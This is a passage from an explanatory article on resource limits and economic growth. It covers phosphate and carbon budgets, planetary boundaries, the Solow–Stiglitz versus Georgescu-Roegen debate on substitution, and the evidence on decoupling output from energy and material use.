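| Phosphate rock | 73 billion tons | 250 million tons | 292 years | 96 years | 161 years |

Jasinski expects growth of close to 2% in phosphate fertilizer up to 2029. Growth at that rate is unlikely to last for a century, because people can eat only so much and population growth is slowing.

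Phosphate rock reserves are unevenly distributed. Morocco has 50 billion of the world's 73 billion tons, which would last it almost 1,400 years at its present output. China mines 44% of the world's phosphate rock but has less than 5% of the reserves, enough for about 31 years. If Chinese production ended and Morocco alone replaced it, Morocco would have to quadruple its output. The world's farmers would then depend on one country much more than oil users have ever depended on Saudi Arabia. Trade is already fragile, since the closure of the Strait of Hormuz seems to be restricting fertilizer shipments, according to the Sustainable Phosphorus Alliance's *Could Critical Mineral Designation for Phosphate Rock Ease Market Tension* (2026).

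Morocco's reserve figure is also uncertain. In 2009 Dana Cordell and colleagues forecast that phosphorus production would peak in about 2033. Soon afterwards, the US Geological Survey raised its estimate of world reserves from 16 billion to 65 billion tons, almost entirely because it adopted a new estimate for Morocco. Critics replied that the new estimate counted some rock as reserves before anyone had properly established its quality and cost. A smaller figure would mean an earlier peak, though probably not as early as 2033.

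Ore grades matter for phosphorus too, and Florida's producers are contending with shrinking reserves and lower-grade rock. In the very long run, the larger problem is that phosphorus has no significant gaseous form to carry it from the sea back to land. Halloy and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 kilograms a second settle into ocean sediment and that the slow uplift of rock returns about as much. Mines now extract phosphorus at roughly the same rate. Once the rich deposits are gone, farms will have to rely mostly on phosphorus recovered from manure, sewage and crop waste.

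Recycling phosphorus is hard but physically possible, because the atoms still exist. The task would also be smaller than current mining volumes imply. Cordell and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth of the phosphorus mined for food ends up in the food people eat. The rest is lost in mining and processing or ends up in field runoff, animal manure and food waste. Phosphorus has a real long-term limit, but there is no sign that we will reach it this century.

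### The carbon budget

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Most of the new trends concerned sinks, the parts of the environment that absorb waste, and Simon would have lost on carbon dioxide. Its concentration will average 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

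Each ton of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of long-term warming, so any temperature target implies a fixed budget of emissions, and the depletion formula applies to it. The Global Carbon Project estimates that 150 billion tons remain in the budget for 1.5°C of warming. People will emit 43.3 billion tons this year from fossil fuels, cement and land use, and at that rate the budget will last about three and a half years.

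Burning all the proved oil reserves would release about 730 billion tons of carbon dioxide, nearly five times the remaining carbon budget, and coal reserves contain even more carbon. The world would therefore exceed that budget well before it ran out of fossil fuels.

But people chose the limit that the budget sets, and no physical process will stop the economy when the 150 billion tons are gone. Each trillion tons emitted adds about 0.45°C of warming, so a year at the present rate adds about 0.02°C, whether or not warming has already passed 1.5°C. Evans reports that the IEA's outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4°C this century. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, it is still possible to return to 1.5°C by 2100, after several decades above that level and a peak of 1.7°C.

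Land and oceans have so far absorbed roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit. If they absorbed less, the same emissions would cause more warming, as in Gazeau's model when waste damages the process that removes it. The evidence on whether these sinks are weakening is mixed. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the land sink weakened badly during the El Niño of 2023–24, then rebounded to a record in 2025. The current El Niño will probably weaken it again in 2027. One good year does not rule out a long decline, which would be hard to detect among swings this large. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air cannot yet replace these sinks, since all such new methods together offset less than 30 minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions each year.

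Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% this year, but the estimate ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and much of the drop comes from the war. The longer trend is more encouraging, as total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. But slower growth extends the carbon budget very little, because even constant emissions use it up. Staying within the budget would require emissions to fall rapidly toward zero.

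### Planetary boundaries

Climate is one of nine processes in the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009. For each process, they chose one or two measurements and set a boundary for each at the level where they judged that the risk of large or irreversible change begins to rise. The boundary for carbon dioxide, for example, is 350 parts per million.

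The latest assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), finds that people have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists those in the assessment's high-risk zone.

| Status in 2026 | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, biosphere integrity, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, synthetic chemicals and other novel substances |
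| Increasing risk | Land use, freshwater, ocean acidification |
| Within the boundary | Ozone depletion, airborne particles |

We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven are at their highest recorded levels. Of the nine, only ozone and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, and the global average for particles can hide dangerous air in particular regions.

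Critics accept that most of the damage is real but question whether the boundaries are limits of the planet. Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. Nitrogen runoff in one river basin has little effect on another, for example, and clearing land can harm wildlife while feeding people. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm similarly saw no evidence of a planet-wide tipping point for biodiversity. Where there is no threshold, setting a boundary means judging how much harm is acceptable, which depends on values as well as science.

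Some boundaries are also so strict that almost any industrial economy would cross them. The one for novel substances requires that no synthetic chemical enter the environment without adequate safety testing, so crossing it is little indication of how much damage chemicals do. Supporters of the framework reply that they set boundaries at the safe end of a range of uncertainty, and that local damage in enough places adds up to a global change. Those are good reasons for caution. They also mean that the count of seven boundaries crossed out of nine measures how far the world has moved from its pre-industrial condition, and can't be used to predict when output will stop growing. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and world output has more than doubled since then.

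### Why sinks come first

Phosphorus waste, like fossil fuel waste, is a nearer problem than supply. Reserves could support mining at the present rate for almost three centuries, but fertilizer and manure already wash enough phosphorus into lakes and coastal waters to feed blooms of algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen that fish need.

Prices help to explain this. Copper becomes more expensive when it is scarce, but nobody owns the atmosphere or the sea, so a company that dumps waste in them usually pays little or nothing and never receives the price signal that Simon relied on. The harm also arrives late and falls largely on other people. The simple waste models overshoot under these conditions.

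Governments can limit pollution when market prices don't discourage it. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed in 1987 to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and manufacturers of refrigerators and spray cans found replacements at modest cost. Carbon dioxide emissions are much harder to cut because fossil fuels still provide about 80% of the power that the world's machines use. Electricity supplies about 23% of final users' energy, and the IEA expects that share to approach 30% by 2035 under governments' stated policies.

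## Can capital and technology replace a shrinking resource in theory?

Substitutes exist for copper in most of its uses but not for phosphorus in living cells. The growth of a whole economy depends on how far total output falls as a resource becomes scarce, and whether more machines or better technology can make up the loss. Economists took up this question in reply to *The Limits to Growth*. Robert Solow, who had built the standard model of economic growth in the 1950s, said he had been "suckered into reading" the book like everyone else. In 1974 a special issue of *The Review of Economic Studies* carried three papers that are still central to the subject, one by Solow, one by Joseph Stiglitz, and one by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production* (Couix, 2019) traces the dispute that followed.

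The models start from a production function, a formula for the output that an economy can get from given inputs:

Y = F(K, R, L)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and R is the amount of the resource that people use each year. The resource comes from a fixed stock, so R summed over all future years can't exceed that stock.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, s, is the percentage rise in the ratio of capital to resource that firms use for each 1% rise in the resource's price relative to capital. If oil becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines, and firms then use about 5% more machinery per barrel, s is about 0.5. If firms can't change the proportions, s is zero.

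Leaving labor aside for a moment, the simplest function with a constant s is

Y = [(1 − b)K^p + bR^p]^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/s

K and R both start at 1, so b is the resource's initial share of income. In the table, b is 5% and capital stays constant while resource use falls.

| Resource use | Output if s = 2 | Output if s = 1 | Output if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
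| 10% | 93% | 89% | 69% |
| 1% | 91% | 79% | 17% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

If s is above 1, the resource is not essential. The economy in the table loses a tenth of its output when the resource is gone, and a little more capital would make up the loss.

If s is below 1, there is an upper limit to the output that each unit of the resource can yield, however much capital people add. The limit is (1/b)^(s/(1 − s)) times the initial yield, which is about 2 times when s is 0.2, 20 times when s is 0.5, and 160,000 times when s is 0.8. The constraint is therefore much milder when s is slightly below 1 than when it is near zero. With s = 0.5, a stock that would last 50 years at the initial rate of use can never produce more than 1,000 years' worth of the initial output, so consumption must eventually fall toward zero.

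Technology can lift that limit if it keeps raising the productivity of the resource. A stock equal to 50 years of current use never runs out if people use 2% of what remains each year. Use then falls by 2% a year, and output can hold steady if each unit of the resource yields 2% more output every year. But the improvement must never stop, because if resource productivity has a ceiling, total output over all time is finite again.

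When s equals 1, production needs some of the resource, but output per unit of resource has no upper limit. Solow concentrated on this case because he found the alternatives uninteresting. If s is above 1, the economy can do without the resource. If s is below 1, it can't sustain any level of consumption forever without technological progress.

### Living on a fixed stock

The function with s = 1 is called Cobb–Douglas:

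Y = A K^a R^b L^(1 − a − b)

A is the level of technology, a is capital's share of income and b is the resource's share. Solow asked whether consumption per person could stay constant forever. He took this standard from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare, and applied it to the worst-off generation. Solow proved that with a constant population and no technological progress, constant consumption is possible if and only if a is greater than b.

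The Canadian economist John Hartwick found in 1977 that a society could replace a shrinking resource by investing all the rent from it, meaning its price minus the cost of extraction, in machines and other capital. As Hartwick describes it in a passage quoted in *Rawlsian Investment Rules for “Intergenerational Equity”*, the present generation converts the resource into machines and lives off what machines and labor produce.

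In Solow's model, extraction costs nothing, so the rent is bY. If society invests this rent each year and output stays constant, capital grows by the same amount every year. The resource use that keeps output constant is proportional to K^(−a/b). Total use over all future years is finite only if a/b is greater than 1, which is Solow's condition.

Suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.05 and capital is initially worth three years of output. Investing 5% of output doubles the capital stock in 60 years, by which time annual resource use has fallen to one sixty-fourth of its initial level. Total resource use over all time is only 12 times the initial annual use, so a stock large enough for 12 years at the initial rate would support constant consumption forever.

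A result this strong is reason to question its assumptions, one of which is that capital never wears out. If a fixed percentage wore out each year, a larger capital stock would need more output to replace what it lost. Beyond some point, adding capital would no longer reduce the amount of the resource that the economy needs. Annual resource use would then have a minimum above zero, and a finite stock of the resource would run out. Without technological progress, constant consumption would be impossible even with s equal to 1.

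Hartwick's rule, which Hamilton (1995) examines under different elasticities, also fails when s is below 1. Investing all the rent then can't keep consumption constant, because total output is finite. A single country can avoid this problem by investing abroad, as Norway does with much of its oil revenue, but the world as a whole can't.

A society that could keep consumption constant might still choose not to. Dasgupta and Heal looked for the consumption path that gives the greatest total well-being when each generation's well-being counts for a little less than that of the one before. In the Cobb–Douglas case without technological progress, consumption on that path eventually falls toward zero. As capital accumulates, the return on further investment drops below the rate at which society discounts the future, and people consume capital that their descendants would have needed. The economist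 Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen later objected to the discounting. He argued that a person who may die tomorrow has a reason to favor today, but humanity will have much the same needs in every century.

### Adding technological progress

Stiglitz named technological change as one of three forces that can offset a limited supply of resources, along with the substitution of capital and the gains from producing on a larger scale. Let A grow at the rate g, population at the rate n, and capital in step with output, while resource use falls at the rate d. As in Nordhaus's simplified economy, but with land left out, output per person then grows at

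(g − bd − bn) / (1 − a)

The term bd is the loss from using less of the resource each year, and bn is the loss from spreading it among more people. Dividing by 1 − a accounts for the extra capital that a richer economy accumulates.

With g = 1%, a = 0.3, b = 0.05, d = 1% and n = 0.5%, output per person grows by about 1.3% a year, compared with about 1.4% in an economy that needed no resource (b = 0). After a century, output per person would be 3.7 times its initial level instead of 4.1 times, although resource use would have fallen by 63%. Stiglitz showed that an economy of this kind can maintain consumption per person by slowing depletion enough whenever n is less than g/b. Here g/b is 20% a year, so even very slow technological progress would be enough for a real population.

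These optimistic results depend on b staying at 5%. In a Cobb–Douglas economy it does, because spending on the resource remains a constant share of income however scarce the resource becomes. If s is below 1, b rises as the resource becomes scarcer. In the same example, growth per person would stop when b reached two thirds. As b approached 1, output per person would shrink by about 0.5% a year (g − d − n), unless technological progress became faster or began to favor the resource. The formula also takes g as given, without explaining where that progress comes from.

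Nordhaus estimated this growth drag for 1980 to 2050. For each resource, he compared expected output with output in an imaginary world where supplies were unlimited and never became more expensive.

| Source of drag | Percentage points of growth per year |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
| Nonfuel minerals | 0.029 |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 |
| Total | 0.309 |

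The total is about three times the drag in the example above, partly because it includes land and pollution. It lowers growth in output per person from 1.6% a year to 1.29%, so people in 2050 would be about 2.5 times as rich as in 1980 instead of three times. The drag would have to be five times as large to stop growth.

The estimates for fuels and minerals come from detailed supply models, but those for pollution are much rougher. For greenhouse warming, Nordhaus chose a cost of 2% of income in 2050 as a compromise between uncertain studies. The economist Martin Weitzman, commenting on the paper, said that spending on pollution control understates the real burden. When cleaning up is difficult, the efficient response is partly to produce less, and clean-up budgets don't include the lost output. He thought the real burden might be two or three times the spending. Tripling the figure for local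 pollution would raise the total to about 0.4 points, still far too little to end growth.

### Machines need materials too

Georgescu-Roegen thought that each unit of output requires some minimum amount of energy and materials, which technological progress can't remove. He argued in a 1971 book that economists should take account of thermodynamics, the physics of energy and its conversion. At a 1976 conference, whose papers appeared in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), he called Solow's result a "conjuring trick". He said that an economist can write any production function on paper, but that building more capital uses up more resources, and a capital stock that grew without limit would soon exhaust them.

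This objection fails as stated. In Solow's model, new machines are part of total output, which takes resources to produce, so the equations already account for the resources used to make them. Couix points out that capital can still grow without limit because resource use per unit of output falls even faster.

Georgescu-Roegen's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that capital and labor are agents that turn materials into products. More or better agents can reduce waste, but they can't create the material they work on. Herman Daly, a former student of his who helped found ecological economics, compared the Solow–Stiglitz model to a kitchen where the cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger from the same flour and eggs by stirring faster and using a larger bowl.

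If an economy starts with the 12-year stock described earlier and follows Hartwick's rule for a thousand years, capital grows to about 18 times its initial level, output stays the same, and annual resource use falls to one thirty-millionth of what it was. If the resource were oil, the world would be producing today's output with about 1,200 barrels a year, and the model includes no other energy source to replace the oil.

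Neither side disputes the algebra. If production has a physical minimum, s must fall below 1 as the economy approaches it, even if s is 1 or more today. In his paper for the 1976 conference, Stiglitz accepted that substitution could be easy now and hard later, but added that it could also be hard now and become easy once scarcity made a different technology worth adopting. He still thought that pessimists should have to show that substitution would fail. Georgescu-Roegen replied that this would be fair only if optimists had first shown that substitution would succeed.

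Solow and Stiglitz did not answer in detail until 1997, when the journal Ecological Economics dedicated an issue to Georgescu-Roegen, who had died three years earlier. Costanza (1997) explains in the introduction that their responses seemed aimed more at Daly than at Georgescu-Roegen, so Daly joined the forum too.

Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years and that nobody took their infinite time horizon seriously. In the meantime, more precise machines could waste less of a scarce material, and people could build those machines from abundant materials. Solow wrote that the entropy law, by which usable energy degrades into unusable heat, had no immediate practical importance for modeling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that the law matters in everyday life because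 nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice.

Limiting the models to a short horizon avoids absurd results such as 1,200 barrels a year, but it also gives up the claim that consumption can last forever, which Solow set out to examine in 1974. Georgescu-Roegen had anticipated this defence two decades before it was made. He argued that if growth can continue only for the immediate future, economists have said nothing about the survival of the species, and if it can continue in every later period too, they need to defend the claim that it can last forever. The short horizon may still be all that matters for governments planning the next few decades.

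Stiglitz also replied that output is the value of services, not a physical quantity. A soda can now contains less aluminum than it used to, and an electronic calculator weighing a few ounces does the work of machines that weighed many pounds. Daly is right about cans, which must have some minimum thickness, but no law of physics sets a minimum weight of material for a dollar's worth of service. Daly insisted that even services require the use of something or somebody for a time. Robert Ayres, an ecological economist, agreed that services have a material base but denied that there is a finite limit to the services a given material can provide, since people can reuse, repair and recycle it. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case, because nobody had worked out how physical quantities and economic value relate.

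The debate involved some confusion about what counts as substitution. Solow's examples in 1974 included replacing oil with coal, and fossil fuels with solar energy or nuclear fusion. The model has only one resource and one kind of capital, so it includes no such switch. Switching from oil to solar panels replaces a stock with a flow, which is a much more plausible way around a shrinking resource than running the world on ever larger machines and ever less energy. Georgescu-Roegen himself wrote that the Earth's entire stock of natural resources is worth no more than a few days of sunlight.

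### Estimates for energy

In 1972 Nordhaus and James Tobin estimated that the elasticity between natural resources and other inputs was above 1, and Solow and Stiglitz cited this as evidence that substitution was easy. Most later work on energy has found lower values. Ernst Berndt and David Wood reported in 1975 that American manufacturers used less capital as well as less energy when energy became more expensive, which counts against easy substitution. A year later, James Griffin and Paul Gregory compared several industrial countries and found that capital did replace energy. Both results may be right, because changes from year to year reflect what a factory can do with its existing equipment, while differences between countries reflect decades of investment.

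More recent studies still tend to put s below 1. In 2008 Edwin van der Werf estimated it from industry data for 12 rich countries, rejected a value of 1 and found considerably smaller values. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found in 2021 that the short-run value for the United States is close to zero. Energy spending provides a rough check, because a price rise increases its share of income only if s is below 1. American energy spending rose from about 8% of GDP in 1970 to about 13% in 1981, after two oil shocks, and fell to about 6% by the late 1990s.

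The later fall came partly from cheaper oil and partly from technology. Hassler and colleagues found that energy-saving progress sped up sharply just as the shocks hit, which made energy much easier to replace in the long run than within a single year. An economy with a low s can therefore grow while using less energy, as long as energy productivity keeps improving. If that improvement slows and s is below 1, capital alone can't make up for the shrinking resource. The resource's share of income would then rise, and so would the drag on growth.

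No estimate from past data can show what s will be when a resource is nearly gone. In the table above, halving resource use reduces output by 3% to 5% in all three cases, and the results differ widely only after use has fallen by 90%. Georgescu-Roegen compared relying on past data to observing one person until the age of thirty and concluding that he will never develop hardened arteries. All the available data come from a period of plentiful minerals, so they would support almost any theory of continued growth.

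A different elasticity, the one between clean and fossil energy, matters more for the depletion of oil, gas and coal. In 2017 Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte estimated it at about 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. As in the first case, fossil fuels would then not be essential, even if energy as a whole is. But fossil fuels supplied most of the energy in the countries and years they studied, and replacing the first half of these fuels may be much easier than replacing the last tenth, which includes jet fuel and the heat for making steel.

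## Has economic output separated from energy and material use in practice?

If capital alone can't make up for a shrinking resource, growth depends on getting more output from each unit of it every year. Economists track this with intensity, the amount of energy, material or pollution per dollar of real GDP. Total use is GDP multiplied by intensity, so for small yearly changes

growth of use = growth of GDP + growth of intensity

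If GDP grows by 3% a year and intensity, the amount of a resource used per dollar of GDP, falls by 2%, total use rises by about 1% a year, since 1.03 × 0.98 is about 1.01. This is relative decoupling, in which use grows more slowly than GDP. After fifty years, each dollar of output would need 64% less of the resource, but the economy would use 60% more of it in total. Absolute decoupling, in which use falls while GDP grows, would require intensity to fall by more than 2.9% a year.

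Even absolute decoupling can be too slow to keep a finite stock from running out. A stock that would last 50 years at the current rate of use would last forever if use shrank by 2% a year. With the economy growing 3% a year, that would require resource use per unit of output to fall by almost 5% a year.

### Energy, carbon and materials worldwide

World energy use grew more slowly than GDP in 2025. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, GDP grew by 3.1% and energy demand by 1.3%, so energy use per unit of GDP fell by nearly 2%. Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions rose by only 0.4%, because low-emission sources supplied nearly 60% of the additional energy, but they still reached a record of more than 38 billion tons.

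The table shows these figures alongside longer trends. The earlier energy data come from Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, part of a progress report on the United Nations' energy goals, and the carbon data come from the Global Carbon Project.

| Quantity | Period | Growth of use per year | Growth of GDP per year | Change in intensity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1990–2010 | 2.0% | 3.2% | −1.2% |
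| Energy | 2010–2023 | 1.4% | 3.1% | −1.7% |
| Energy | 2025 | 1.3% | 3.1% | −1.8% |
| Carbon dioxide, including land use | 2016–2025 | 0.3% | about 3% | about −2.7% |
| Materials | 1970–2024 | 2.4% | about 3% | about −0.6% |
| Materials | 2015–2022 | 3.2% | just under 3% | slight rise |

Energy use has grown more slowly than economic output, a pattern known as relative decoupling. The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) reports that the world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000, although total energy use has risen by roughly half. Energy use per unit of output fell by about 2% a year from 2010 to 2019, but by only 1.3% a year from 2019 to 2024. Most of that slowdown came from China, where the yearly improvement dropped from nearly 4% to 0.6% as the economy shifted toward exports and heavy industry. China's rate recovered to more than 3% in 2025.

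At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, nearly 200 governments agreed to aim for a 4% yearly improvement in energy efficiency by 2030. The IEA says the world is far from meeting this target. If GDP grew by 3.1% a year, a 4% improvement would reduce energy use by about 1% a year.

Part of the improvement comes from the switch to renewable electricity. A coal plant burns coal containing about 2.5 units of energy for each unit of electricity it delivers, and loses the rest as heat. Primary energy, which is energy in the form in which people first obtain it, includes all the energy in the coal but only the electricity from a solar panel. Replacing the plant with panels therefore reduces primary energy use by more than half. The fuel saving is real, but it can happen only once for each coal plant.

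Material use has separated least from economic output. The International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, published by the UN Environment Programme, estimates that people used 30 billion tons of materials in 1970 and 106 billion in 2024. The total covers crops and timber, fossil fuels, metal ores, and minerals such as sand. Use per person rose from 23 to 39 kilograms a day.

A different series, in the UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production*, gives a higher total, which rose 25%, from 92.1 billion tons in 2015 to 115.1 billion in 2022. World GDP grew by 20% to 23% in those years, depending on the method used to compare prices between countries. By this measure, the world didn't achieve even relative decoupling. The WBCSD's *Global Resources Outlook 2024 Implications for Business* (2024), a brief for companies, similarly describes GDP per ton extracted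 as stagnating.

### Moving production abroad

A country can appear to decouple growth from emissions by closing its steelworks and importing steel instead, because territorial accounts assign emissions to the country where they occur. Consumption-based accounts assign them to the country whose people buy the final product, so they add the emissions from making imports and subtract those from making exports.

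The usual measure of a country's material use is domestic material consumption, which is extraction plus imports minus exports. The *Cuenta de flujos materiales* (2026), from Spain's national statistics office (INE), gives 398.5 million tons of extraction, 251.5 million of imports and 174.4 million of exports for 2025. Spain's consumption was therefore about 476 million tons, the most since at least 2012, although its carbon dioxide emissions are well below their 2012 level.

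Spain's material consumption is 9.6 tons per person, against a world average of 14.4 tons in 2022, even though Spaniards are much richer than the average person. Spain's figure is low partly because this measure counts imports by their own weight. A kilogram of imported copper counts as one kilogram, even if a mine in Chile dug up 170 kilograms of rock to produce it.

Material footprint corrects for this. UNEP's *SDG Indicator 12.2.1* defines it as the global material extraction attributed to a country's final demand, so the Chilean ore counts toward the footprint of the country that buys the finished product. In 2015 Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated footprints for 186 countries and found that decoupling in rich countries was smaller than official figures suggested, or absent. On average, a 10% higher GDP went with a 6% higher footprint. Imports therefore accounted for much of rich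 countries' apparent progress on materials.

Whether rich countries have decoupled economic growth from carbon emissions depends on the period. Glen Peters and colleagues estimated in 2011 that net emissions embodied in these countries' imports from developing countries rose from 0.4 billion tons in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008. The increase was larger than the cut in emissions within the rich countries' own borders, so their combined decoupling up to 2008 was an effect of trade. Richard Wood and colleagues later found that these transfers peaked in about 2006 and then declined, so offshoring can't explain why rich countries' emissions have continued to fall since.

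Offshoring explains none of the decoupling in the table of world figures, because every import is another country's export.

### The rebound effect

More efficient machines usually save less energy than engineers expect, because they make energy services cheaper and people use more of them. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that disappears:

rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

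If a new car needs 20% less fuel per kilometer and its owner responds by driving 5% farther, fuel use falls by 16% instead of 20%. A fifth of the expected saving is lost, which is called a rebound of 20%. The owner may also spend the money saved on a flight, and the fuel it uses is an indirect rebound. Across a whole economy, efficiency also lowers the price of energy and speeds up growth, which both increase energy use. If the rebound exceeds 100%, efficiency raises total energy use. The English economist William Stanley Jevons claimed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption in this way.

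Estimates of the direct rebound effect for households in rich countries mostly fall between 10% and 30% of the expected energy savings. Economy-wide rebound is harder to measure because nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency gains. Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

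World figures for energy use and GDP already include any rebound, so the observed decoupling is what remains after it. Rebound explains why decades of better engines, lamps and motors have produced only modest decoupling. It also makes forecasts based on engineering savings too optimistic. If rebound cancels half the savings, a program designed to cut energy use by 2% a year will cut it by only 1%.

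Smil expects people to keep turning efficiency into more consumption, as they did with cheaper lighting and larger cars. His reviewer in The New Atlantis replies that this could continue forever only if people's appetite for larger houses, cars and steaks had no limit. The reviewer cites the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel, who examined a hundred resources in the United States, from cropland to nickel, and found that use of more than a third had peaked. This is good evidence that demand for particular things can saturate, but it covers only one country and leaves out the materials other countries used to make American imports.

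### A review of 835 studies

*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 835 peer-reviewed articles on GDP, resource use and greenhouse gas emissions, selected from more than 11,500 screened papers. Relative decoupling was common for materials and emissions, but long-term absolute decoupling was rare. Some industrialized countries had recently cut their territorial carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew, but their consumption-based emissions had fallen by less.

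The review found no comparable decoupling for useful exergy, the part of energy that does work at the point of use, such as moving a car. Economies have mostly saved primary energy by converting it into useful work with less waste. GDP per unit of useful work has changed much less. Energy savings will therefore slow as conversion approaches its physical limits, unless economies produce more value from the same amount of useful work.

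The team concluded that decoupling at the rates observed so far could not deliver large, rapid cuts in resource use or emissions. They recommended adding strict limits on total use and "sufficiency" measures, which reduce demand itself. Their conclusion is based on past rates, and most of the studies used data from before solar power became cheap, so it does not establish how fast decoupling could go with cheaper clean technology.

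### Countries that cut emissions while growing

In *Is green growth happening?* (2023), Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel tested whether the countries that had succeeded in decoupling were doing it fast enough. They examined 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, using consumption-based emissions so that moving factories abroad would not count as a cut. Eleven achieved absolute decoupling: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

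Vogel and Hickel then gave each country a share of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C in proportion to its population. At the rates the eleven countries had achieved, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%, a cut of about 1.4% a year. In that time they would emit 27 times their shares. To stay within those shares while growing, they would have had to decouple about ten times as fast by 2025.

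Cuts were slow however the carbon budget is divided, but the size of the shortfall depends on the division. Rich countries emit more per person than the world average, so equal shares per person give them very little time. The 1.5°C target also makes the test extremely demanding, with or without growth. If the world cuts emissions by the same percentage every year, staying within the budget requires that percentage to be at least this year's emissions divided by the remaining budget. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts the budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C at 1,035 billion tons.

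| Target | Budget (billion tons) | Yearly cut in emissions | Yearly cut in emissions per unit of GDP, with 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 29% | 31% |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 8% | 11% |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 4% | 7% |

Emissions per unit of GDP have been falling by just under 3% a year. Ending growth would barely make the 1.5°C target easier to meet, since a country that can cut emissions by 29% a year could probably manage 31%. For 2°C, growth accounts for a large part of the required improvement, so the dispute over whether rich countries should keep growing matters more for that target.

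More countries have cut emissions while growing since Vogel and Hickel's study period. CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil carbon dioxide emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the decade before. These figures cover territorial emissions only. The 40 economies produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions, so their cuts have a limited effect on the total.

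Emissions figures for single years can be misleading, as those for 2025 and 2026 show. Emissions in advanced economies rose by 0.5% in 2025, the first increase since 2018 apart from the post-pandemic recovery, partly because a cold winter increased heating and expensive gas led American power companies to burn more coal. India's emissions fell that year, largely because a strong monsoon boosted hydropower and reduced the need for air conditioning. The Global Carbon Project expects India's fossil emissions to rise by 4.4% in 2026, while those of the United States fall by 1.3%, the European Union's by 1.5% and Japan's by 1%.

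China produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, more than any other country. Its emissions were roughly level in 2025 and will probably fall by 0.9% in 2026. Carbon Brief reports that China's emissions from oil will drop by 4.6%, the largest drop of any major region. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) write in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* that world emissions have not yet peaked.

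### Two readings of the record

Supporters of green growth, the view that GDP can keep rising while environmental damage falls, look mainly at how energy is changing and how fast. Solar panels cost about 90% less than in 2010. In 2025 they generated nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than twice as much as in 2022, and met more than a quarter of the growth in world energy demand. Generation from renewables and nuclear power grew by more than total electricity use did, so coal-fired generation fell.

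The solar power, wind power and electric vehicles added this year will avoid about 0.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide, two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise have added. On those figures, adding clean technology about one and a half times as fast would stop emissions growing. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) cites an estimate that the world is heading for 2.6°C of warming by 2100, down from 4°C before the 2015 Paris Agreement.

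Green-growth authors also point to goods that need less material. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map, a music player and a shelf of reference books. Sceptics answer that people then buy other things with the money they save, and that world material use has kept rising through decades of such improvements. Services need materials too, as Daly argued, and the people who provide them spend their wages on houses and cars.

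UNEP's International Resource Panel expected material use to rise by about 60% between 2020 and 2060 on existing trends. It said sweeping policy changes could cut that growth by a third while the economy kept growing and well-being improved. Material use would still rise even then, so this scenario falls short of absolute decoupling.

Both sides can therefore be right about different quantities. Emissions are close to leveling off and could soon fall while the world economy grows, but progress is currently far too slow to meet the climate targets. Worldwide material use shows no sign of peaking.

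### Why materials are harder than carbon

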